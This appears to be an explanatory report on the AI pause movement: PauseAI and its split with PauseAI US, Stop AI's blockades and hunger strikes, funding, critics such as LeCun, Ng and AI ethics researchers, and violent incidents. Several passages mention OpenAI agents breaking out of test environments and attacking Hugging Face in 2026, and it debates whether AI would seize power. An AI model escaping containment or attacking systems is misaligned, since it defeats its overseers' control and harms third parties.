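*Explaining the Joke* is a first-hand account by a volunteer who handed out flyers to find out how strangers react. They were most suspicious when they thought the volunteer was in favour of AI. Between a quarter and a half were open to the idea that AI might cause human extinction. Most of the others did not argue, but became more interested when the conversation turned to jobs or deepfakes. People who stop to talk are not a random sample, but this is direct experience of the public's reaction, which Eneasz does not offer.

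Some researchers worry about how activism affects the people inside a movement. Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, accepts that climate activists did well at getting money into renewable energy. But he argues that alignment research is harder to speed up with money, because progress is difficult to measure and the problem keeps changing. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he doubts that AI safety should trade some of its culture of understanding the situation clearly for more successful activism.

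Another critic, in *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?*, thinks the group copies the climate movement without the conditions that made it work. Climate protesters can point to a scientific consensus. Without one, the critic says, someone blocking the door of an AI company looks like a caricature of a doomsayer, as an Extinction Rebellion protester would have in the mid-nineteenth century. The critic is right that AI researchers remain far more divided than climate scientists, but more than a hundred AI professors have signed the statement on extinction, and PauseAI doesn't block doors.

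Several people who work on AI policy also avoid PauseAI US because of how Elmore attacks colleagues online, and PauseAI itself has broken with the American group.

### PauseCon and technical safety work

Part of the distance between researchers and campaigners may come from seeing one another mainly on social media. In 2026 PauseAI US held a conference in Washington called PauseCon, where it trained volunteers to lobby and arranged meetings with congressional offices for at least sixty of them. The organisers told volunteers to obey the law, be polite to officials and ask for a treaty. One participant, who was from MIRI but came in a personal capacity, had read the arguments about PauseAI online and was surprised by how much of its platform he agreed with.

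His account, posted on the EA Forum, nevertheless led to a dispute. His talking points included that PauseAI US does not work with AI companies, because people who do so too easily adopt the industry's outlook, and that the group would "cautiously support some technical safety work". A commenter called the caution "insane". The commenter argued that a large core of people believe AI poses no risk and will keep advancing it whatever worried researchers do. On this view, if a few safety researchers give up a project because it might also make AI more capable, they barely slow anyone down and leave the world less prepared. The commenter concluded that anyone who can see how a project might help alignment should pursue it.

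The participant from MIRI defended the caution but not a general suspicion of safety research. He said he supported many kinds of alignment work, including most research into what happens inside a neural network, even if some of it also helped companies train better models. He objected to projects that are alignment work in name only. His main example was the attempt to automate AI research, which companies present as a route to alignment but he expected mostly to bring dangerous systems sooner.

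The two were closer than their language suggested, since both would fund much of the same research. They disagreed about whether work that speeds AI up can still be worthwhile for safety, which depends on whether a pause is achievable. Someone who thinks AGI is coming regardless will want every alignment project that might help, while someone who expects a treaty can be more selective.

For a safety researcher at an AI company, the talking points are also a criticism of their job, so it is easy to see why they would stay away. Other campaigners are more welcoming. In a comment under da Rui and Fournes' post, the PauseAI Australia director told a technical researcher that the group's meetings with politicians could not work without research like the commenter's to cite.

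### Who pays for pause groups?

PauseAI's $600,000 covered three years of work in more than fifteen countries, or about $200,000 a year. In mid-2026 its leaders expected the money to run out in October. They said they needed $300,000 a year to keep operating, about $1 million to grow as planned and about $3.5 million to expand all of their work. PauseAI US is also small, with three employees.

Other AI safety work attracts far more money. Kairos, which develops talent for the field, announced in 2026 that it had raised $50 million for two years from Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. That is more than a hundred times PauseAI's average annual income.

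The difference does not prove that large funders have a policy against campaigners. In *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, a donor who listed PauseAI US among the top candidates for a gift wrote that, as far as they could tell, Open Philanthropy had not explicitly ruled out any strategy for reducing existential risk. Elmore describes a subtler influence in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, arguing that the people at the top of effective altruism affect what others are able to think because they decide whom to fund and whom to treat as an expert.

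Sympathetic donors also have practical doubts. One thinks PauseAI's strategy is close to the best available but had not donated because the group doesn't operate in the United States or China, where companies build nearly all frontier AI. The donor guessed that a treaty would be three times as likely to succeed if American policymakers pushed for it than if Australian ones did, but admitted having no evidence for the number. An Australian volunteer replied that countries outside the US-China rivalry might propose terms that neither side could offer without appearing to give in.

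Elmore's hostility to Anthropic drew another donor to PauseAI US. This donor was looking for causes that would not soon be "inundated with Anthropic money", and thought the company's staff were unlikely to support a group whose leader condemns them for working there.

### Has the field neglected the public?

PauseAI argues that it needs more money to organise voters. Like the lobbyist whom Will Petillo described, da Rui and Fournes find that sympathetic politicians hesitate to act without voters' support. They believe that AI safety has researchers and policy experts to brief those politicians, but almost nobody organising the voters.

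They list five conditions for a pause:

1. a public mandate strong enough to reward leaders who sign;
2. agreement among experts and other influential people that pausing is responsible;
3. political will in several major powers;
4. a technical and legal plan that is ready to use;
5. the ability to turn a sudden crisis into political action.

PauseAI says it can work on the first, third and fifth conditions, and leaves the others mainly to experts and policy groups. By this reasoning, a researcher who stays out of PauseAI to protect a reputation for neutrality may still help the campaign by supplying the second condition. Bengio's distance from the group could help in this way.

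Fournes is more than 80% confident that PauseAI could build a large and effective movement in under two years with ten times the resources. There is reason to discount this, because he was asking for money at the time and his post describes some of the group's results too generously. It says that people who joined the London march in February 2026 because of present-day harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord" at the assembly afterwards. An attendee replied that nobody seemed to have changed their mind, and that the organisers had agreed on the demand before the march. The neglect of movement building also doesn't prove its value, since funders may have examined it and found it unpromising.

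But many insiders agree that the field has kept too much to itself. In a survey about two years earlier on the community's biggest mistakes, 17 prominent AI safety experts complained mainly that it was too theoretical and too insular, according to Transformer. Some of the community's most influential members have since begun appealing to the public. MIRI treated public persuasion as a distraction for decades, but its president, Nate Soares, has toured with a book for general readers and spoke at Stop the AI Race's march in March 2026.

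## How do accelerationists, extinction-risk sceptics and AI ethics researchers react?

Most AI safety researchers who avoid pause groups still agree with them that advanced AI could be catastrophic, but other critics do not argue from that premise. Accelerationists think delay would do more harm than the technology. Sceptics such as the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng consider extinction too unlikely to plan for. AI ethics researchers, who study bias, labour conditions and other effects of existing systems, object that talk of extinction distracts from what companies are already doing.

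### Accelerationists and the cost of delay

In the manifesto that Santiago Cortés quotes, the writers behind e/acc argue from the second law of thermodynamics that the universe constantly creates and expands life. They expect markets and technology to develop beyond human comprehension. They conclude that technocapitalism "cannot be stopped", so people should build ways to steer it and ensure that consciousness survives, in human form or any other. The movement calls itself leaderless, but its best-known voice was an anonymous account, @BeffJezos. In late 2023 Forbes revealed that the account belonged to Guillaume Verdon, a former Google quantum computing engineer who had founded an AI hardware company.

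The claim that nothing can stop AI is a weak argument against a pause. If it is true, pause campaigners are wasting their time but not delaying AI. Accelerationists who oppose a pause presumably think one could happen.

The technology investor Marc Andreessen made a more practical case in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023). He wrote that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, because AI could prevent many common causes of death, and he called deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder. Ng cites nuclear power as a precedent in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026), a letter to readers of his newsletter. He argues that oil companies spread exaggerated fears of nuclear power, and that millions of people died early from air pollution caused by the power stations that countries used instead.

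Arithmetic can partly settle how much delay a given risk would justify. About 60 million people die each year. If, for illustration, more advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 6 million more deaths. If a pause would also remove a probability *p* of AI killing all 8 billion people, it would save lives on average as long as its length in years was less than 8 billion × *p* ÷ 6 million, or about 1,333 × *p*.

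The table applies this to several estimates of the risk, including Ng's. In a December 2023 statement to a US Senate forum, he put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a century at roughly one in 10 million, according to Constantin (2026), *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*.

| Whose estimate | Probability of catastrophe | Longest pause worth its cost |
|---|---|---|
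| Ng | 1 in 10 million | Just over an hour |
| Joseph Miller of PauseAI, for GPT-5 | About 1 in 10,000 | Seven weeks |
| Nora Belrose, an opponent of a pause | 1–2% | 13 to 27 years |
| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic | Above 10% | More than 130 years |

These people were estimating slightly different events over different periods, so only the very wide range of their estimates matters. The figures in the last column are also calculated as if a pause would remove the whole risk. If it removed a tenth of the risk, each figure would be a tenth as large. Accelerationists can reasonably say that campaigners rarely show how a pause would make later AI safer. But someone who accepts even Belrose's estimate can't reject a pause of several years just by counting the patients it would fail to save. Belrose rejects it for a different reason, the danger of a global tyranny.

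Pause advocates also think a delay would do less harm than accelerationists claim. PauseAI's proposal would leave existing systems and narrow medical ones alone, so some of the benefits would still arrive. Some PauseAI supporters want the same cures as Andreessen. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* describes Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student who took up biology because she hoped to extend human life. She came to believe that AI could wipe out humanity within two years, put her degree on hold and now volunteers for PauseAI.

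### Does regulation concentrate power?

Accelerationists also fear what governments would do with the power to approve AI models. David Sacks, the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026, made a prediction about this after the Democrats won that November's midterm elections. According to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), he predicted that Congress would create a federal AI department and require its approval for every frontier model. Officials would then withhold approval until a company dealt with whatever they called misinformation. He said the result would be a "surveillance and censorship state" strengthened by superintelligence.

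The government already has some of this power. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to two of its models. The company blocked everyone because it could not check users' citizenship. Sacks defended the administration the next day. His warning about political misuse may still be right, but it applies to the emergency powers he defended as well as to a licensing agency.

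Pause campaigners also worry about concentrated power, mainly in companies, and PauseAI wants democratic control before training resumes. This only partly answers the objection, because a treaty body strong enough to inspect data centres everywhere would also be powerful, as Belrose pointed out, and voters would have little direct control over it.

An approval agency would not satisfy everyone who wants a pause, either. David Krueger, the AI researcher who suggested the format of the 2023 extinction statement, told The Indian Express in *The AI safety debate* that "regulation is not enough" and called for an immediate, indefinite, international moratorium on frontier AI.

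### "Doomer" and "decel"

A "doomer" is someone who expects AI to end in disaster. A "decel", short for decelerationist, is someone who wants technology to slow down, and the word lumps AI campaigners together with people who oppose economic growth. Santiago Cortés also records "safetycel", for people who put safety first. All three are usually insults, though "doomer" is now ordinary enough that journalists use it for people they take seriously. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, for example, introduces interviews with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

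The first word describes a prediction and the second a policy, and many people fit only one of them. Scott Alexander puts the risk of AI destroying the world at about 20% but favours only short pauses. Several people who marched in London in February 2026 objected to data centres' water use or the copying of artists' work, and someone can want AI to slow down for those reasons without expecting a catastrophe.

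The word "doomer" had entered official argument by August 2025, when Sacks wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". He argued that doomers had expected one company to pull ahead with self-improving AI, but the leading models had stayed close together. A year later he told OpenAI and Anthropic that they had a duopoly and that, by their own account, self-improving AI was widening their lead. He added that he couldn't see what they saw in their laboratories. If their account is accurate, his main evidence against the doomers has weakened.

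Officials have otherwise tended to attack the warnings and the motives behind them. Sacks spoke of "fear-mongering" in October 2025 and of "a panic" in September 2026. President Trump said the fear of an AI takeover was a "hoax" and, according to Business Standard's *Pacing the AI frontier* (2026), described AI's critics as "very negative forces".

Industry money supports both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections), launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million to promote deregulation and faster AI development. By May 2026, a technology industry super PAC was running ads about immigration enforcement, which suggests that its strategists did not expect words like "decel" to persuade voters.

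By September 2026, the labels "decel" and "accelerationist" described the dispute poorly, and neither clearly fit Dario Amodei of Anthropic or Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. That month Amodei called for AI companies to slow capability gains, but insisted that he did not mean stopping. Zuckerberg opposed an industry-wide slowdown but had delayed one of his own products over safety concerns.

### LeCun and Ng: too early, and too unlikely

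LeCun and Ng both opposed the 2023 letter from the beginning. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, and Ng helped start Google Brain and the online education company Coursera. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that somebody had put LeCun's name on the letter without his agreement. In Fortune's *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (2023), Ng called the proposed pause "a terrible idea" because only governments could enforce it.

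*Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause* transcribes an online event on 7 April 2023 in which the two set out their objections. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had no doubt that machines would surpass people in every domain within the next few decades, but he thought it premature to discuss their safety. He said that nobody yet had a blueprint for human-level AI, and that nobody can design seat belts for a car that doesn't exist. He also compared a teenager, who learns to drive in about 20 hours, with a language model, which trains on around a trillion words. A person reading eight hours a day would need 22,000 years to read that many. Ng expected perhaps fifty years of further work and could not see how a six-month pause at the start would help.

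LeCun also thought that AI would have no reason to seize power. He argued that humans want to dominate one another because they evolved as a social species, but engineers can give machines submissive objectives. He found it very unlikely that people clever enough to build a superintelligence would be too stupid to give it good goals.

LeCun thinks governments should regulate products and leave research alone. He compared the pause to the Ottoman Empire's ban on the printing press, which he blamed for making the empire an intellectual backwater. Ng said that the newest chatbots were already less toxic than earlier models, and that more safety research would be better than a blanket halt. He also said that a government can order a company to switch off its servers, whereas no one can recall a dangerous virus once it escapes.

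One LessWrong reader of the transcript replied to the argument about dominance that a powerful system could destroy everything of value by accident while pursuing almost any goal hard enough, without robots, weapons or a desire for power. Another quoted Ng's claim that an AI capable of outwitting humanity was decades away and predicted that the claim would look wrong in time.

Neither man has changed his conclusion since. In September 2026 Ng told Bloomberg TV that extinction warnings were "much more science fiction than science", though he accepted that AI poses cybersecurity risks (NDTV, *Much More Science Fiction Than Science*). Two weeks later LeCun told Forlini that he was not worried "at all" about extinction or the break-in at Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). In his view, OpenAI's agents did exactly what people had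 asked of them, in test environments that were "leaky and horribly designed", and such incidents are "totally preventable".

The incident weakened the seat-belt argument, because by 2026 engineers had systems that could break out of a test environment and attack another company, and so had something concrete to make safe. It did not refute LeCun's narrower claim that today's language models won't lead to human-level intelligence. He has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs to build "world models", which learn about the physical world and which he expects to overtake language models. He therefore has a reason to think nobody yet has the blueprint for dangerous AI, but he also has a commercial interest in world models succeeding.

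LeCun's opponents can also use his explanation of the break-in. A pause campaigner can agree that good engineering would have prevented it and point out that OpenAI, with more money than almost any other developer, did not do that engineering. LeCun argued in 2023 that builders would be competent enough to control what they built, but in 2026 he says that many AI laboratories do not understand basic cybersecurity.

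Other extinction-risk sceptics take the incidents more seriously. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) argues that AI already does harm and that constant talk of the end of the world has made the situation worse. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" if the companies carry on as they are. Both give reasons other than extinction risk to restrain AI companies.

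### The ethics researchers' reply

The 2023 letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the risks of large language models. The paper's listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, did not welcome the citation. They replied on 31 March 2023 in a statement on the website of DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded.

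One group of AI ethics researchers agreed with some of the pause letter's recommendations, such as marking synthetic media, which they had proposed themselves. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations. They argued that the letter's language about powerful digital minds makes AI seem more capable than it is, which leads people to trust chatbots too much and to blame the machine for harm when they should blame the company that built it.

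The four researchers traced this to longtermism, a philosophy that gives great weight to the distant future and which they consider dangerous. They listed three harms that were already happening: companies were exploiting workers and taking data without permission, synthetic media was spreading, and power was becoming concentrated among a few people. They asked for laws forcing developers to disclose their training data and model designs and holding them accountable for what their products do. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, such as migrants facing automated border checks, artists, gig workers, and moderators traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems.

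Mitchell's more practical complaint, in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, was that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. She also said that ignoring present harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have".

In their statement, Gebru and her co-authors go too far in claiming that the letter addresses none of the ongoing harms. The letter's first questions are about propaganda and jobs, and its passage about "unelected tech leaders", which they quoted with approval and which Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) reprints, concerns concentrated power. They were right, however, that the letter's questions leave out stolen data and badly paid workers. A six-month halt to training larger models would not have helped moderators working on existing ones.

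Many of the signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed shared these concerns. Unlike e/acc, both sides also saw the race to build larger systems as a choice. Gebru and her co-authors wrote that it is "not a preordained path" and blamed the profit motive. They rejected a campaign that asked the public to fear AI when, in their view, the public should be holding companies to account.

Pause advocates usually reply that people can worry about both existing harms and future dangers. Rules that make companies prove a model safe before release could protect artists' work and also catch dangerous capabilities. But a campaign has limited time with a politician and has to choose what to raise first. The reply is convincing only if a pause group will spend some of that time on existing harms.

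### The alliance in London

PauseAI's British chapter tried this in February 2026 by organising a march with Pull the Plug. Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, had started Pull the Plug only a few months earlier. They wanted legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI should be developed, while PauseAI wanted a halt to training the most powerful systems.

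Lurken told Transformer that there were "good points on both sides" of the argument between safety and ethics, and that nobody had to choose between them. The groups agreed to demand that the heads of AI companies publicly support a pause, and to use slowing down as a common message. They divided the other topics among the speakers. PauseAI's leaders talked about existential risk, while Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a class action against Apple, talked about corporate power and barely mentioned AI.

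The crowd was just as mixed. A picture-book illustrator had spent six hours making a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything". Callum Burns-Curd, who has a master's degree in computational intelligence, doubted that current models could do anything catastrophic, but the speed of progress alarmed him. He mentioned the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips destroys humanity to make more of them.

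The alliance left several differences unresolved. A citizens' assembly with binding powers might reject a pause, or allow powerful models and forbid trivial ones, which is roughly what marchers who objected to AI-made memes seemed to want. PauseAI's plan would do the reverse, letting people keep making memes with existing models. The groups also differ on tactics, as members of Pull the Plug have disrupted an industry dinner, while PauseAI does not allow civil resistance.

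It was also an alliance between campaign groups, and doesn't show that Gebru, Bender or their co-authors have changed their minds about longtermism. Joint marches would not require them to. The Pro-Human open letter, another coalition effort of 2026, called for limits on both the development and the use of AI, so signatories did not have to choose between the two. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70*, a large bipartisan group of people and organisations signed it.

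### Who gains from warnings of doom?

Critics from all three camps suspect that warnings of catastrophe serve commercial interests. Bender called some of the 2023 letter's claims "unhinged" and thought that such hype helped companies sell AI. Others suspect regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to keep competitors out. Ng wrote in another newsletter letter, *The Psychology of AI Doom*, that developers of large models had pushed governments to burden their rivals, including those who give their models away. *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026) reports that LeCun now worries more about capture than about extinction.

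Regulatory capture usually works through fixed costs. If every developer must pay $20 million for testing before a release, a company with billions in revenue can easily pay it, but a start-up with $30 million in the bank may give up. PauseAI's proposal has this problem because it would require approval to train models with about one billion parameters or more, a size that small companies and university groups can reach.

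A true pause that barred anyone from training a model stronger than today's best would keep that model's owner from moving ahead, while everyone behind could still catch up. In *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, software engineering professor Diomidis Spinellis accused the 2023 letter's signatories of hypocrisy on these grounds, noting that the limit matched OpenAI's newest model and that many signatories worked for the company's competitors. Suspicion of the leading companies is therefore much more relevant to a licensing scheme than to a pause.

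The signatures show a similar pattern.

| Text | What it asks of AI companies | Supporters from the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training larger models for six months | Elon Musk; the heads of Stability AI and Conjecture |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Nothing specific | The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
| Researchers' letter, July 2026 | Nothing yet; it asks the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI research | Staff and executives of leading companies |
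| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Admit outside evaluators and slow down together | Amodei, with support from Sam Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis |

Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories of the extinction statement on its first day. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes the request in the July letter, and Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, lists the executives who backed Amodei. The heads of the leading companies have signed warnings and later backed a coordinated slowdown, but they have not signed the letter that asked them to stop. One would expect this both from people using fear to their advantage and from people who are frightened but won't stop alone.

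Money links some of the warnings to the industry. The Musk Foundation gave the Future of Life Institute about €3.5 million in 2021, making it the institute's largest listed donor. Musk publicly launched a competitor to OpenAI in July 2023, a few months after signing the institute's letter. In 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, transparency rules and controls on chip exports, none of which is a pause. PauseAI's total budget since 2023 is a small fraction of Anthropic's gift, so any funding it has received from AI companies must also be small by comparison.

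The accusers also contradict one another. The investor Steve Eisman thinks AI companies have no lasting advantage over competitors and are trying to "manufacture a crisis" to get one, according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*, whereas Sacks thinks the two leading companies already have a duopoly. LeCun shares the worry about regulatory capture, but he calls talk of AI killing everyone the worst marketing campaign imaginable and considers Amodei "deluded", which implies that Amodei believes what he says.

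In a post of 13 September 2026, quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), Sacks told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down without waiting for a law or an exemption from antitrust rules. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". OpenAI had already paused its largest planned training run of one kind after its security incidents. But Sacks also argued that caution after the Hugging Face break-in was simply good business, so a company that slowed down would prove little to him. A company could also fail this test and still sincerely support a conditional pause, because it may want everyone to stop but refuse to go first if it believes its rivals will carry on.

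The timing gave people another reason for suspicion, because OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic at a valuation that might reach $2 trillion. Yet warning that a product could kill its customers is an unusual way to attract investors, and Altman suggested that OpenAI might postpone its sale over safety concerns.

The charge that these warnings are marketing fits people who leave AI companies least well. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that the fear inside was "not a marketing stunt" and that executives soften their language for the press (posts reproduced in Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*). Ng dismissed the wave of warnings that followed as "PR". Constantin looked for a campaign behind the posts and found people imitating one another, including technology workers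 who had turned Coxon's resignation into a joke. Marcus thinks Coxon is wrong about extinction, but said there was no real evidence for a claim that he was a Democratic operative.

The critics have interests of their own. Jensen Huang told Hong (2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*) that the chance of an AI doomsday was 0%. His company, Nvidia, sells the chips that a pause would leave idle.

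## Does confrontation help or harm the cause?

Pause campaigners have repeatedly split over confrontation. Holly Elmore says she threw Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner out of PauseAI because they wanted to break the law. In 2024 the two men founded Stop AI, which removed both the following year. In 2026 PauseAI disowned the leadership of Elmore's organisation, PauseAI US. Her volunteers lobby politely and obey the law, but she publicly condemns people who work at AI companies, which PauseAI thinks a peaceful movement shouldn't do.

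### Stop AI's blockades

Reichstadter and Kirchner wanted to use civil disobedience, openly breaking a law and usually accepting arrest, to draw attention to a wrong. Reichstadter had done this before. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that in 2022 Reichstadter chained himself to a security fence and climbed a bridge in Washington to protest the Supreme Court's abortion decision.

Members of Stop AI blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, and police arrested some of them. A blockade does little to slow AI development directly, because staff can work from home and the chips that train a model are in data centres elsewhere. Its effect has to come from the attention it attracts and the court case that follows, in which the defendants can explain their reasons to a jury.

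The case made national headlines in November 2025, when a member of the defendants' legal team served Sam Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage in a San Francisco theatre with the basketball coach Steve Kerr. A month later Reichstadter was in the county jail for allegedly disobeying a judge who had barred him from OpenAI's premises after an earlier arrest. It is unclear whether the trial over the blockades has ended in a conviction, or whether Altman ever testified.

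### The hunger strikes

A hunger strike puts pressure on a company without harming its staff or blocking its doors. On the ninth day of his thirty-day strike outside Anthropic's offices in September 2025, Reichstadter told Futurism that AI companies had no right to endanger his family's lives and should "stop the global race toward really dangerous AI". Anthropic does not appear to have answered him publicly.

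Michaël Trazzi held a shorter strike outside Google DeepMind in London and asked for less. He wanted Demis Hassabis, the company's head, to say publicly that the company would stop releasing frontier models if the other leading developers did the same. Trazzi stopped after about a week for medical reasons, and Denys Sheremet, who had joined him, stopped after about two. Google DeepMind told the press that safety and responsible governance were priorities but did not make the promise.

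Neither hunger strike won its demand, and Futurism describes Reichstadter's as a failure. A hunger strike usually works by shaming its target in front of people whose opinion matters to it, but few of Anthropic's or Google's customers had heard of these men. Still, Trazzi's request for a conditional promise later became the single demand of Stop the AI Race, and Reichstadter joined its march in March 2026.

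### The lockdown at OpenAI

In November 2025, OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place. According to Goldman, callers had told the police that Kirchner, then 27, was threatening to go to several of the company's offices to "murder people".

Stop AI was one of the sources of the warning. In a statement that day, summarised in Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, the group alleged that a senior member had renounced non-violence and assaulted a colleague who stopped him from trying to buy weapons. It feared that he would attack OpenAI's staff, so it told the authorities and the AI companies. Goldman's account differs slightly. She reports an alleged assault on Matthew Hall, one of Stop AI's leaders, during an internal dispute in which Kirchner reportedly suggested giving up non-violence.

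No attack followed. Kirchner disappeared and was still missing in July 2026, so he has not answered the allegations, and no court has tested them.

Stop AI, a group built on civil disobedience, says that members came to fear one of their colleagues, expelled him and warned the people at risk, which did some damage to their own reputation. Critics of the movement can fairly point out that such a group attracted him, and defenders can fairly point to how his colleagues responded. The episode supports Elmore's decision to keep him out of PauseAI, though she says she made it because of his tactics and doesn't claim to have foreseen any violence.

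### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 someone attacked Altman's house in San Francisco with an incendiary weapon. Police arrested a 20-year-old, Daniel Moreno-Gama. He is accused of the attack, and also of going to OpenAI's headquarters, trying to smash its glass doors with a chair and threatening to burn the building down. It is unclear whether a court has reached a verdict.

PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said the suspect had never been a member, though he had used both groups' online forums. According to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), he joined the group's public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None contained an explicit call to violence, but moderators found one ambiguous and gave him a warning. He had no role in the group and attended no events. PauseAI banned him after the attack. A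 moderator began deleting his messages, as usually happens with a ban, but stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might need them.

One of those messages, from December 2025, read, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." A volunteer could have written the same sentence to recruit people for a march, so a moderator would have found it hard to treat as a threat.

Several months before the attack, Stop AI says, he introduced himself on its forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Someone gave him a firm yes, and he stopped posting.

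Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter critical of what she calls AI panic, told Goldman that the groups share responsibility even though they never advocate violence. She argues that young, anxious people who constantly hear that extinction is imminent may turn to extreme action. A LessWrong commenter wrote that if you tell people a company is about to kill them, they will find it strange when you then ask them only to debate or campaign, and may conclude that you don't believe your own warning.

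PauseAI replies that the alternative to an organised peaceful movement is "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone", with nobody to urge restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's five co-leaders, similarly told Goldman that the attack made non-violent organising more important, because organising gives people an alternative to violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing groups that want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force. He pointed to the Luddites, English textile workers who, in his account, turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints.

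One case can't show whether campaign groups make violence more or less likely. If the allegations are true, neither forum gave the attacker a peaceful outlet that he wanted, which counts a little against PauseAI's argument. But he was told on both that violence was unacceptable, and he could have read equally frightening predictions in books or in interviews with the heads of AI companies. To measure the groups' effect, researchers would have to compare frightened people who join them with similar people who don't.

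Apart from the moral question, violence also makes no sense as a way to get what these groups want. PauseAI wants a treaty that binds every developer in every country, and attacking one executive doesn't bring that closer. It could easily make politicians less willing to meet the volunteers who ask for one. Elmore was travelling to Washington to prepare a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the attack happened, and when she landed she faced questions about a man she had never heard of.

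### PauseAI breaks with PauseAI US

PauseAI used to list Elmore among the leaders of its national chapters and PauseAI US among its national organisations. By mid-2026 it described PauseAI US as a separate body with its own leadership and approach. When PauseAI appealed for money on the EA Forum that summer, a reader replied that nobody could fairly judge it without knowing its history with PauseAI US, and that a one-line disclaimer was not enough. A staff member promised a fuller answer.

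Soon afterwards, PauseAI's chief executive emailed supporters to say that the organisation "officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership" because of Elmore's public attacks on individuals. The wording would allow PauseAI to work with the American group under a different leader, and the email welcomed American volunteers. PauseAI says it criticises what people do but never attacks their character, because such attacks are "not aligned with our fundamental commitment to nonviolence". It added that the movement would not win by vilifying people it wanted to bring to the table. PauseAI also believes the AI safety community is starting to change its mind about a pause, and it wants to make that change easy.

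PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* condemns the attacks on Altman as morally wrong and says the movement works through good faith and respect.

Elmore has neither reconciled nor apologised. Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates and volunteers for PauseAI US, interviewed her again after the split. When he introduced her as the founder of PauseAI, she corrected him, saying that her organisation is called PauseAI US and that there are "other PauseAIs in other countries" (Shapira, in *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*). In the title of one of her essays on infighting, she denies that the Judean People's Front and the People's Front of Judea, feuding rebel groups in Monty Python's *Life of Brian*, should make peace. She seems to mean that some quarrels within a movement are about real differences.

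The two organisations differ in tone more than in policy or tactics. Both want an international treaty and forbid their volunteers to break the law. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* (2026), an account of PauseAI US's lobbying conference, praises the group's non-violence and the persistence of its local organisers. Someone who met PauseAI US only through its volunteers might not understand what the dispute was about.

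### Should a campaign condemn people or only their actions?

In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith, a well-known AI safety researcher who had worked for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, announced that he was joining Anthropic. Elmore's public comment was "Sellout", according to *The moral critic of the AI industry*, an interview with her on LessWrong. She later defended it to Shapira in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, saying, "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic." In the same interview she called Amanda Askell, who works on the character of Anthropic's models, one of the most egocentric people ever.

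Her reasoning starts from the chance of disaster, which she puts at roughly 50 to 60%. She compares AI development to a speeding train with no brakes, and doesn't trust anyone who is reluctant to stop it first and discuss the destination afterwards. In her view, people who hope that Anthropic or OpenAI will bring in a new era are helping to carry out a coup against everyone else on Earth, since nobody elected them to do it. She therefore sees no polite way to deliver the criticism, because she thinks wrongdoers will object to the manner of any criticism they don't want to hear.

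She also thinks confrontation works. According to a LessWrong commenter's summary, she argues that this is an emergency, that polite criticism is too easy to ignore, that an angry confrontation can be the first step towards changing someone's mind, and that naming people brings in donations and recruits.

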